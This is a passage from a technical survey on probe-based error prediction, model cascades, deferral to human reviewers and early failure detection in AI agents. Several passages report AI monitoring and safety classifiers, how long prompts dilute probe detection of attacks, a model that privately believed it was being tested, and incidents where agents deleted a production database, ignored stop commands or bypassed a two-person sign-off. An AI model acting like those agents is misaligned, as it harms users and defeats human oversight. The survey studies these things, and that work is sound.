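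As a compromise, Damani and colleagues suggest training the model to state a confidence and setting the threshold later. Their reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states exactly q, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence. On HotpotQA, accuracy was about one point lower (62.1% against 63.0%), and calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, so a gate could use it without reading hidden states.

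Che and colleagues recommend the same division of labour, with a larger weight on accuracy, because the model answers every question in training and so does not learn a habit of abstaining. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a linear readout of the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so the repaired system was in effect a probe with a gate.

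## Retrying or passing the question to a stronger model

When a gate stops an answer, the system can use more computation on the question or pass it to a larger model, then check the new answer the same way. A cascade starts with the way of answering that needs the least computation and moves to the next each time the gate stops an answer. A router picks one model before any model answers. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) also describes hybrids that can skip or reorder models. HARISSA can skip models but can't reorder them.

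### The HARISSA policy

Alkiek and colleagues designed HARISSA for organisations that keep their data on their own hardware. The largest model they can run may still be too weak for some questions, so a person has to answer those. In the "device" set-up, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answers either directly or after reasoning at length. In the "server" set-up, the choice is between four Qwen models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all of which answer directly.

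Three thresholds control the search described at the start, which runs from the cheapest method to the most expensive. The policy skips a method if its predicted chance of success is below the skip threshold, and stops searching once an answer's probability of being right reaches the acceptance threshold. It never skips the last method, so the search always produces an answer. If the final answer's probability of being right is below the deferral threshold, the policy passes the question to a person.

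The thresholds should minimise

loss = P(wrong answer delivered) + λ × average seconds + μ × P(deferral)

where λ is the price of a second and μ the price of a deferral, both as fractions of one delivered wrong answer. On the device λ is 0.001, so 1,000 seconds of waiting count as much as one wrong answer. On the server λ is 0.02, so 50 seconds do. Server time may well cost more, but a wrong medical answer is just as harmful there.

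### Reasoning only when the direct answer looks wrong

The table shows the device results on MedQA with deferral switched off. The last column is the loss per 100 questions, calculated from the accuracy and time in each row.

| Policy | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Share sent to reasoning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 78.8% | 9.8 | 0% | 22.2 |
| Majority of three direct answers | 80.0% | 29.1 | 0% | 22.9 |
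| Always reason | 86.2% | 81.0 | 100% | 21.9 |
| FrugalGPT | 85.6% | 70.6 | 75.0% | 21.5 |
| Self-REF | 84.5% | 45.0 | 43.4% | 20.0 |
| HARISSA | 85.7% | 33.0 | 28.6% | 17.6 |

HARISSA's accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of always reasoning, a gap of about six questions in 1,273, and it took well under half the time. Averaged over MedQA, MedMCQA and BBH, it was 0.8 points less accurate than always reasoning and 2.7 times faster. Retrying in the same way, by taking the majority of three direct answers, raised accuracy by only 1.2 points.

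FrugalGPT and Self-REF are earlier cascades that differ mainly in how they judge an answer. FrugalGPT scores the text with a separate small language model. Self-REF trains the answering model to write a confidence token after its answer and uses that token's probability. On the device, all three cascades try the direct answer first, so the average time is

time = direct answer + share sent on × reasoning

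For HARISSA, this is 9.8 + 0.286 × 81.0 = 33.0 seconds. It reaches the same accuracy as FrugalGPT but rejects far fewer direct answers.

The formula also implies that such a cascade saves time on this model only if it uses reasoning on fewer than 88% of questions. On Google's Gemma 4, the limit for MedQA is 33%, because reasoning takes only 1.5 times as long as answering directly. HARISSA reasoned on 69% of MedQA questions with Gemma, and over the three tasks it was only 1.1 times faster than always reasoning.

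The check before generation contributed nothing to the device results. The best skip threshold was zero on all three tasks, because the prompt probe was weak on medical questions and trying a direct answer takes little time. Removing the skip should therefore change nothing, yet Alkiek and colleagues report 86.6% at 39.7 seconds for HARISSA without it. Differences of a point and several seconds may thus come from how the thresholds happened to be chosen. Fine-tuning mattered more, since the same policy on an unmodified model scored 83.2% at 36.5 seconds.

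All three tasks are multiple-choice, and the probes and thresholds came from other questions in the same sets. An open-ended or unfamiliar question could be harder to judge. The timings come from a data-centre graphics card, so a phone or laptop would be slower.

### Choosing among models of different sizes

On the server, removing the skip lowered HARISSA's accuracy from 81.8% to 75.5% and raised its time from 11.6 to 13.3 seconds. The 2-billion-parameter model takes 5.8 seconds per MedQA question and gets fewer than half right, while checking all three smaller models' prompts takes only 0.23 seconds.

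Alkiek and colleagues emphasise that HARISSA beat FrugalGPT and Self-REF by 12 points on MedQA at about the same speed. A harder test is to compare HARISSA with the 4-billion-parameter model answering every question. That model's row in the table below and the losses are calculated from the accuracies and times they report.

| Policy | MedQA accuracy | MedQA seconds | MedQA loss | MedMCQA loss | BBH loss |
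|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model only | 78.8% | 9.8 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 28.6 |
| FrugalGPT | 69.4% | 11.4 | 53.4 | 60.1 | 42.2 |
| Self-REF | 69.7% | 11.4 | 53.1 | 58.3 | 42.7 |
| HARISSA | 81.8% | 11.6 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 24.9 |

FrugalGPT and Self-REF were both slower and less accurate on MedQA than this single model, because they kept returning the smallest model's answers. HARISSA clearly beat the single model on BBH but did slightly worse on both medical sets, on the measure it is designed to minimise. This comparison is worth running first when building a cascade.

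Deferral on the server has a more serious flaw. The policy uses the same threshold to accept an answer and to decide whether to defer, so it can defer only questions that reach the last method. On the server's medical questions, the search never got as far as the 27-billion-parameter model, so the policy deferred nothing, although 18.2% of its MedQA answers and 39.8% of its MedMCQA answers were wrong. On the device, where the search often reached the last method, the policy deferred 23.7% of MedMCQA questions and cut wrong answers from 31.5% of all questions to 17.4%.

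The answer probe did not cause this problem, since it beat the rival signals in five of the six comparisons at 10% deferral described earlier. A separate, stricter deferral threshold would let the system use the probe's ranking.

A router chooses a model before any answer is generated, so it avoids generating answers that are then discarded. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict from the prompt whether each model in a pool would solve a maths or coding problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, routing with these probes matched the best single model's accuracy at up to 70% lower cost.

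Their results also suggest that this kind of forecast gets harder as models reason more. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was probably still present in a form that a linear probe couldn't extract. A router that uses a linear probe may therefore be least reliable at high effort, where a wrong forecast wastes the most computation.

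### Limits on accuracy and speed

A cascade usually saves computation without beating its strongest model. To see why, compare a two-stage cascade with using the stronger model on everything. The two differ only on questions where the gate accepts the weaker model's answer, so

change in accuracy = right answers accepted that the stronger model would have missed − wrong answers accepted that it would have got right

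with both terms as shares of all questions. The weaker model has to know things that the stronger one doesn't, and the gate has to recognise when.

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested many pairings of small decision models with larger language models, and most were no more accurate than the better model alone. In one of the more promising cases, models with accuracies of 86.3% and 91.2% reached 93.2% together, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.5 to 3.3 points.

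At least one of HARISSA's four models was right on 95.3% of MedQA questions, compared with 88.4% for the largest model alone. But running all four and choosing the answer with the highest probe score gave an accuracy of only 89.7%, and took more than twice as long as running the largest model. Alkiek and colleagues had calibrated each probe on one model's answers, and the scores were not good enough to choose between models.

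A system that is fast on average can also be slow on some questions. A MedQA question that HARISSA sends to reasoning takes about 91 seconds, ten more than if the model had reasoned straight away. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) measured such delays in cascades that grade students' work. With OpenAI's GPT models, the cascade cut the median time from 3.4 to 1.2 seconds compared with always using the large model, but it cut the 95th percentile only from 11.2 to 10.5 seconds.

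### Asking a teacher a question

A system can also ask for help partway through a solution. Luo, Dahan and Zhu used a probe to decide when a "student" model working on a maths problem should ask a "teacher" model a question. In most of their tests, the teacher was the same model with the same information, so this was closer to a structured retry than to escalation.

In the basic version, the student pauses every five steps and drafts several questions. A small neural network reads the student's hidden state before and after each question and predicts how often the student would go on to reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the student sends the teacher the question with the highest prediction, then uses the reply to rewrite the current step. A stricter version sends the question only if a separate model, trained to score individual steps of reasoning, also rates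 the current step as weak.

With the stricter gate, 51.4% of the cases that triggered a question were ones the student had got wrong at baseline. The fairer comparison is with the gate that used the probe alone on all three problem sets, where the figure was 29.7%. Much of the selectivity therefore seems to come from the step-scoring model. Luo, Dahan and Zhu compare the 51.4% with 23.3% when there is no gate, which overstates the improvement because the ungated run used only one of the three sets and left out the Olympiad problems, which the student fails more often. The detailed counts for that run also give 21.1%, not 23.3%.

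Detecting errors led to few corrections. Accuracy on the triggered cases rose by only 0.22 percentage points with the stricter gate and fell by 1.31 points with the probe alone. A stronger teacher did not reliably help either. When a 14-billion-parameter model taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model, results improved slightly with the stricter gate, but asking the larger model at fixed intervals gave worse results than letting the smaller one teach itself.

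### Cascades built for production

Some of the best-documented probe cascades come from AI companies that screen conversations for misuse. Their probes predict whether a conversation is harmful or high-stakes, not whether an answer is wrong. Their accuracy figures therefore don't measure error prediction, but their designs and compute requirements are still informative.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the paper's cascade, a prompt that scores below a lower threshold counts as harmless, and one that scores above an upper threshold counts as an attack. A language model reads the prompts that score in between and decides.

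The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers. A cascade that costs about a fiftieth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt had a lower test error than Flash alone, but the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. The test error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all traffic is harmless.

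Long prompts were the main difficulty. Training on them raised the cost 22-fold, so Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on both. Some of the long prompts contained an attack request surrounded by whole code repositories.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
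| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose 50 harmful tokens each score +5, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a 200-token prompt the average is +0.5, so the probe raises an alarm. In a 900,000-token prompt the average is almost exactly −1, so it doesn't. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but its score is still an average. Taking the highest score avoids the dilution, but a long harmless prompt is then more likely to produce one high score by accident. The probe with ten-token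 windows is a compromise between averaging and taking the highest score, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for their cascade experiments.

An error predictor that averages over a long answer could fail in the same way. One that reads only the last token, like HARISSA's, avoids diluting the signal through averaging, but it depends on the relevant information still being present at that token.

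Anthropic uses a similar screen against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a cascade of two language models, in which the smaller model checked all traffic and passed about 10% to the larger one. The smaller model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but accounted for 77% of the total because it checked every exchange. They then replaced it with a linear probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reuses hidden states the protected model has already computed.

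In the final version, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a fine-tuned language model. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the language model 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or roughly one in a hundred of those escalated. It used about an eighth of the computation of the earlier two-model cascade, and about a fortieth of that of a single large classifier run on all traffic.

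In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation. The researchers propose using the probes as a first filter before analysis that takes more computation.

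Anthropic also runs monitors based on tools that translate hidden states into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One model turns a hidden state into a description, another tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

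Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives a reason for monitoring hidden states directly, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But Lindsey does not consider the text-based tools reliable enough to be the main defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general and describes the effectiveness and limits of many techniques as poorly understood.

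Several features of these screens should also work for detecting wrong answers. A first stage that uses little compute can raise many false alarms if the next stage is accurate, because a false alarm then leads only to a second check instead of a refusal. Combining the scores from both stages may also help. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and language model made fairly independent mistakes, and that averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone.

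The upper threshold in the Gemini cascade transfers less well to error prediction. A system can refuse an obviously harmful prompt immediately, but when an answer is almost certainly wrong, the question should go to a stronger model. The second stage is also harder, because it has to answer the question correctly rather than just recognise a dangerous request.

An error gate will also likely need to escalate more than 5.5% of questions. If 20% of answers are wrong, even a perfect predictor that escalates 5.5% of questions leaves 14.5% of them with wrong answers.

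An error predictor estimates the probability of error, and a stakes probe could help to set C, the harm done by a wrong answer, which varies from one conversation to the next. The cost rule's threshold is c/C, so with c = 5, lowering C from 100 to 20 raises the threshold from 5% to 25%.

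## Deferring to human reviewers

The cost rule withholds an answer when its chance of being wrong is above c/C. If a person then takes over the case, c has two parts: the cost of the review itself and the harm from the reviewer's own mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model is wrong on a case, q the probability that the reviewer is wrong on the same case, and v the cost of the reviewer's time and the user's wait. Delivering the model's answer costs pC on average and deferring costs qC + v, so the system should defer when

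p > q + v/C

With C = 100, v = 5 and a reviewer who is wrong 2% of the time, the threshold is 7%.

A high error score is therefore not always a reason to defer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. The doctor is even worse at it. With invented error rates, the losses look like this:

| | Model wrong | Doctor wrong | Loss if delivered | Loss if deferred |
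|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented mole | 10% | 2% | 10 | 7 |
| Possible melanoma without pigment | 30% | 35% | 30 | 40 |

The system should defer the first case and keep the second, although the second has three times the error score. No threshold on p can do this, because any threshold that defers a 10% risk also defers a 30% risk. (If the system can abstain at a loss below 30, perhaps by recommending a biopsy, that beats both options in the second case.)

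### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training the handover rule on the reviewer's past decisions as well as the right answers. The older approach, rejection learning, applies a fixed penalty whenever the model declines to decide a case. Madras and colleagues replace that penalty with the reviewer's actual loss on the case. They prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, for example because the reviewer is always right. Thresholding a fixed error score also assumes that the reviewer's loss is the same on every case.

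*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats "defer" as one more label that a classifier can choose. Training raises the score of the right label on every example, and also the score of "defer" if the expert got that example right. Suppose the classifier's best label has a 60% chance of being right. If the expert has an 80% chance of being right, an ideally trained classifier gives 33% of its probability to that label and 44% to "defer", so it defers. If the expert's chance is only 50%, the classifier gives 40% to the label and 33% to "defer", so it answers.

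A simpler method is to fit one predictor for the model's errors and another for the reviewer's, then compare their predictions. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this gives the right rule in principle, but the model can't adapt to the reviewer's strengths. In their toy example, the reviewer is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model can only separate labels with a straight line. A model trained on all the cases will probably fit neither group well, whereas one trained together with the deferral rule can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the reviewer.

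Few organisations will retrain a large language model to suit their reviewers, so the simpler method is more practical for a gate. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that freezes the model and learns only who should answer. A probe builder could do something similar by fitting a second logistic regression to the same hidden states, with labels for whether the reviewer was right. Collecting those labels takes a lot of work, because reviewers have to answer questions whose answers the builder already knows. DeSalvo and colleagues reduce this work by consulting at most one expert per training example. Their method matched the accuracy of consulting every expert while using less than 40% of the queries.

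Much of the evidence for learning to defer comes from simulated reviewers. Madras and colleagues used simulated ones because real decisions were hard to obtain. Mozannar and Sontag used human labels for one set of images but simulated experts for chest X-rays.

### What reviewers do with flagged cases

A reviewer's average error rate is a poor estimate of q, because a gate sends people the hard cases. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested people on images that a model had deferred, half of which the model would have got wrong. People who knew that the model had deferred were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% for those who did not. Showing people the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. People did best when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction.

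Even so, the reviewers were wrong on about 40% of these images, only ten percentage points fewer than the model. With C = 100, each review would reduce the expected loss by about 10, so a review would be worthwhile only if v were below that.

Telling reviewers that a model has deferred can also lead them to make more errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made treatment decisions with an AI system that withheld some of its predictions. Withholding them partly offset the harm from inaccurate predictions, but clinicians who knew that the system had abstained made significantly more false negative errors. They may have taken a missing prediction as reassurance. If so, the notice should make clear that an abstention isn't a negative result.

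Hiding the model's output is also harder when it is a long answer, since the reviewer then has to write one from scratch. That may lower q, but it raises v. Showing the reviewer a proposal to approve is quicker, but people who review proposals all day tend to approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

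In a test reported by the website Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier that Anthropic now uses by default blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. However, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which Hyrax takes as a sign that they read plans more carefully than individual commands.

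Suppose a reviewer caught 13.6% of errors and approved everything else. On a case with a 30% chance of error, the review would reduce the expected loss by 0.136 × 30 = 4.1, less than its cost of 5. Consulting this reviewer would be worthwhile only if the error score exceeded 37%. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, recommends giving reviewers the evidence, the model's uncertainty, its sources and clear criteria. It also notes that most independent tests of such oversight have used simulated conditions.

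### When cases have to wait

Reviewers have limited time, so each deferral can delay others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models this as a queue. In each round, a question arrives and a language model answers it. The system receives a confidence level for the answer and either delivers the answer or puts the question in the queue. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. Reviewers never make mistakes and finish a case in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight cases.

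The best policy defers when the expected loss from delivering the answer is greater than the cost of the review plus all the extra waiting it causes. For the last question of a run, with b cases already in the queue, this works out as

p > 0.25 + 0.03 × (b + 0.65) / 0.35

The threshold is 31% with an empty queue, 56% with three cases waiting and 73% with five. The threshold is at least this high earlier in the run, because a waiting case can also delay questions that arrive later. Once the queue is full, the system has to deliver every answer.

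The system must also learn how often answers at each confidence level are wrong. It gets a label only for questions it defers, and only after a reviewer has finished with them. If it relies on simple averages and the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, it can stop deferring questions at that level, get no more labels and never correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore uses a cautious lower bound on accuracy, which moves towards the observed accuracy as labels arrive. This makes it defer more questions at first and so collect more labels. A variant called KL-PBD+ uses a smaller safety margin.

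They tested the policies on streams of 100,000 questions, measuring confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. A probe's score, divided into bands, could replace this measure. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (NuminaMath) and medical questions (MedMCQA). Each figure is a policy's loss minus that of an ideal policy that knows the true accuracies, with one wrong answer counting as a loss of 1.

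| Policy | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+ | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Simple averages | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Treat agreement as a calibrated probability | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| KL-PBD+ ignoring the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

Ignoring the queue was by far the worst choice on the two harder sets, NuminaMath and MedMCQA. It mattered little on GSM8K, because the model was right about 95% of the time and the queue was almost always empty. Treating agreement as a calibrated probability beat KL-PBD on NuminaMath, where agreement was informative, but failed on MedMCQA, where even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time.

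Simple averages were also erratic. With a smaller Qwen model on NuminaMath, their extra loss ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs and tended to be higher in runs that deferred less.

Review speed limits what any policy can achieve. On synthetic data, KL-PBD's overall accuracy was 77.1% when reviewers finished a case in 20% of rounds and 99.4% when they finished one every round. Those figures count every deferred question as correct. If reviewers made mistakes, the thresholds would have to rise by q, and some of the labels the system learns from would be wrong.

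### Which cases are worth reviewing

With a fixed review budget, the obvious approach is to start with the highest error scores. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that a reviewer's time may do more good on a less risky answer that is easier to correct. They rank answers by

review value = risk × fixability × impact / cost of review

A wrong number has a fixability of 1, because the reviewer can copy the right one from the cited table. A claim that overstates its scope has a fixability of 0.09, because the evidence may not point to a single correction. Park and colleagues give the wrong number an impact of 1 and the overstated claim an impact of 2, and they set the cost of every review to 1. A wrong number with a 50% risk therefore has a review value of 0.50, and an overstated claim with a 90% risk has a review value of 0.16.

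They tested the ranking on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them containing planted errors. The budget allowed 144 reviews, and answers that nobody reviewed still reached users.

| Share of wrong answers (lower is better) | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Not reviewed, or reviewed but not fixable | 88.1% | 71.6% |
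| Not reviewed, weighted by impact | 54.9% | 66.8% |

The two rankings nearly tie in the first row because both are close to the limit. With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, at least 60% of the wrong answers must go unreviewed. In the second row, the new ranking did better because it sent about 102 fixable errors to reviewers, compared with 43 for the other ranking. But it did worse on the third measure, because the more serious errors were harder to fix. In one breakdown by error type, it left every overstated claim unreviewed.

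No human reviewers took part, and Park and colleagues set the fixability values by hand. Raising the two numbers behind each value by 0.2 erased the advantage (88.8% against 88.1%). The second measure also gives no credit for blocking a wrong answer that the reviewer can't correct, although blocking it would prevent the harm.

The deferral rule at the start of this section gives a similar ranking without that problem. A review reduces the expected harm by (p − q)C, so reviewers with limited time should start with the cases where this reduction is largest per minute of review. C includes the impact of an error, and p − q includes what the reviewer can change by correcting or blocking the answer.

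### Handoffs that fail

A deferral also does no good if the person can't act in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI systems, from chatbots to coding agents. In 60 of them (8.6%), the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. All but six involved highly autonomous systems. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

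In 42 incidents (6.0%), someone tried to stop the system or hand over control, and the attempt failed. An alignment director at Meta sent an agent repeated commands from a phone to stop deleting emails from a Gmail inbox, but they had no effect. By the time the director reached a computer and ended the process, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

These percentages don't estimate how often handoffs fail, because incident databases don't record successful ones. The second group also includes incidents other than failed deferrals. In 25 of the 42 incidents the system had little autonomy, and many of these involved chatbots that carried on after a user objected.

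The individual cases are more useful because they show how an approval step can be missing or easy to bypass. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked routine, and nobody had to approve the export. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off for production changes. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

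To avoid such failures, a gate has to hold the answer or action until the reviewer responds, and the agent must not be able to approve its own request. The gate also needs a default for when no reviewer is free. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the system delivers its answer when the queue is full. For a payment or a deletion, refusing is usually safer, because the user can ask again later.

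## Predicting failure while an agent is still working

An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a search or clicking a button, reads the result and chooses what to do next, often for dozens of steps. If a probe could predict failure partway through a run, a gate could transfer the task to a stronger model or a person before the agent wasted the remaining steps.

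Predicting failure during an agent's run is harder than checking a single answer. A grader usually marks only the final outcome, so a failed 50-step run has one label, which doesn't show which step went wrong. Errors also compound. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, the agent gets through 50 steps without one only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The gate also checks a new score at every step, so it has 50 chances to raise a false alarm on a run that is going well.

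### One threshold for the whole run

Suppose a gate wrongly flags 1% of the steps in successful runs. If the steps are independent, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of successful 50-step runs will trigger at least one alarm. Keeping that share to 10% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per step.

Steps in a real run are not independent, so the rate at which each check stops successful runs doesn't determine the rate for the whole run. In an example from *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two checks each let 98% of successful runs through. Together they let through 98% if they stop the same successful runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones.

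The simplest solution is to calibrate on whole runs. The builder collects successful runs, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of these maximums. A run triggers an alarm if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so about 10% of similar successful runs will trigger a false alarm, regardless of how scores within a run are correlated. The runs need to be similar in length too, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high score.

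Ruan and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each of the first six rounds. They try 46,656 combinations of settings on validation runs and keep the one that saves the most computation while letting enough successful runs through. That combination may have done well partly by chance, so a guarantee requires testing it on fresh runs. Even if every successful run in the fresh sample gets through, the sample must include 59 successful runs to show with 95% confidence that the settings let at least 95% of such runs through. Showing at least 99% with the same confidence requires 299.

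### Wrong tool calls

Some steps are easy to grade. When an agent calls a tool, such as a booking system, a grader can compare the call with the correct one. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 requests each. For each model that got more than about 80% of the calls right, they fitted logistic regression probes to the hidden state at the last token of the call, one for every fifth layer.

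The errors included calls that software couldn't parse, arguments of the wrong type, missing arguments, invented names, unnecessary calls, and plausible but wrong values. Ordinary software can catch many of these, but it can't easily catch a wrong value, such as the wrong date for a booking. Wrong values were the most common error in nearly every model that Yeats and colleagues kept.

For most models, the probe's AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. It was about 0.06 higher on average for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with around 8 billion. The baseline was perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own tokens low probabilities. Its AUROC averaged 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones, so the probe improved on the baseline most for small models. Each test set contained only about 20 to 40 wrong calls, so the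 figures for individual models are rough.

The probes also detected unfamiliar kinds of error. After training on wrong values, missing arguments and unparseable calls, many of them scored above 0.75 on the other three types. (Attackers can also induce wrong tool calls, a problem covered later.)

These AUROCs still imply many false alarms. To catch 90% of the wrong calls, probes on the largest models flagged about 34% of the right ones, and probes on the smaller models flagged 50% to 60%. If calls were independent, a 34% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 98% of runs of ten correct calls. Results were better on a second set of about 35,000 requests, where probes on five of the smaller models reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98.

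A wrong call doesn't always ruin a run, because the agent may see an error message and try again. The agent can also make ten valid calls without achieving what the user wanted. Predicting how the run will end therefore requires examples of whole runs.

### Escalating in the middle of a task

In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a predictor from an agent's own past successes and failures. In their system, a small open model operates a desktop computer, and Claude Opus 5 takes over if a gate fires. Opus 5 also splits each task into subgoals and checks whether the agent has reached them.

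Wang and colleagues first ran the weak agent on 99 practice tasks and stored its final-layer hidden states in two banks. The query bank holds the state at the end of each task prompt, along with whether the agent completed the task. The action bank holds the state at the end of each action, along with whether the agent reached its current subgoal. The manager's checks provide these subgoal labels, which cover parts of a run but not individual actions.

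For a new hidden state h, the error score is

score = d²(h, successes) − d²(h, failures)

where d is the distance from h to the average state in each group. A higher score means that h is closer to the past failures. The distance is a Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway.

Subtracting the two distances cancels the squared terms in h and leaves a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, so the score is a linear probe of the form w · h + b. The paper calls this method training-free because fitting it requires only averages and a covariance matrix. This differs from how a logistic regression is fitted, but it still requires labelled runs.

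One gate reads the prompt and can escalate a task before the weak agent starts. The other reads the hidden state after every action and escalates the first time the score crosses its threshold. Both thresholds come from an escalation budget. Suppose the budget allows 20% of tasks to be escalated at the start and 40% overall. The runtime gate sees only the remaining 80%, so it should escalate

(40% − 20%) / (100% − 20%) = 25%

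of them. Its threshold is then the 75th percentile of the maximum scores in the practice runs that passed the first gate. Wang and colleagues themselves chose 25% at the start and 50% overall, which makes the runtime share one third. In the tests, between 43% and 64% of tasks were escalated, depending on the weak model.

The table shows results on 262 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the weak agent.

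| Set-up | Tasks completed | Dollars per task |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent with manager | 41.15% | 0.137 |
| Random escalation at a similar rate | 61.72% | 0.377 |
| Both gates | 67.94% | 0.405 |
| Both gates and observer (full LEASH) | 73.66% | 0.412 |
| Opus 5 alone | 72.90% | 0.509 |

The full system matched Opus 5's success to within two tasks, at 19.2% lower cost. After the handover, the weak model keeps following the run as an observer, and if its hidden state resembles those from past failures, Opus 5 has to reconsider its next action. Without the observer, the gates finished five points below Opus 5 but 6.2 points above random escalation.

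The observer may not have caused the improvement. Adding it raised the total by 15 tasks, but ten of these came from tasks on which it never intervened. Much of the gain may be run-to-run variation, and variation of that size could also account for the near tie with Opus 5. It may also explain why the agent completed 71.65% of tasks with only the runtime gate and no observer, more than with both gates.

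The underlying signal was modestly predictive of failure. For the two weak models with published comparisons, predictions made before the task had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.60, and those made during it had AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.58, respectively. A preliminary test had given 0.997 because steps from the same task appeared in both the training and test data.

### Failing runs, hard tasks and long runs

A score can predict failure without detecting anything wrong with the current run, because agents fail more often on hard tasks and failing runs often last longer.

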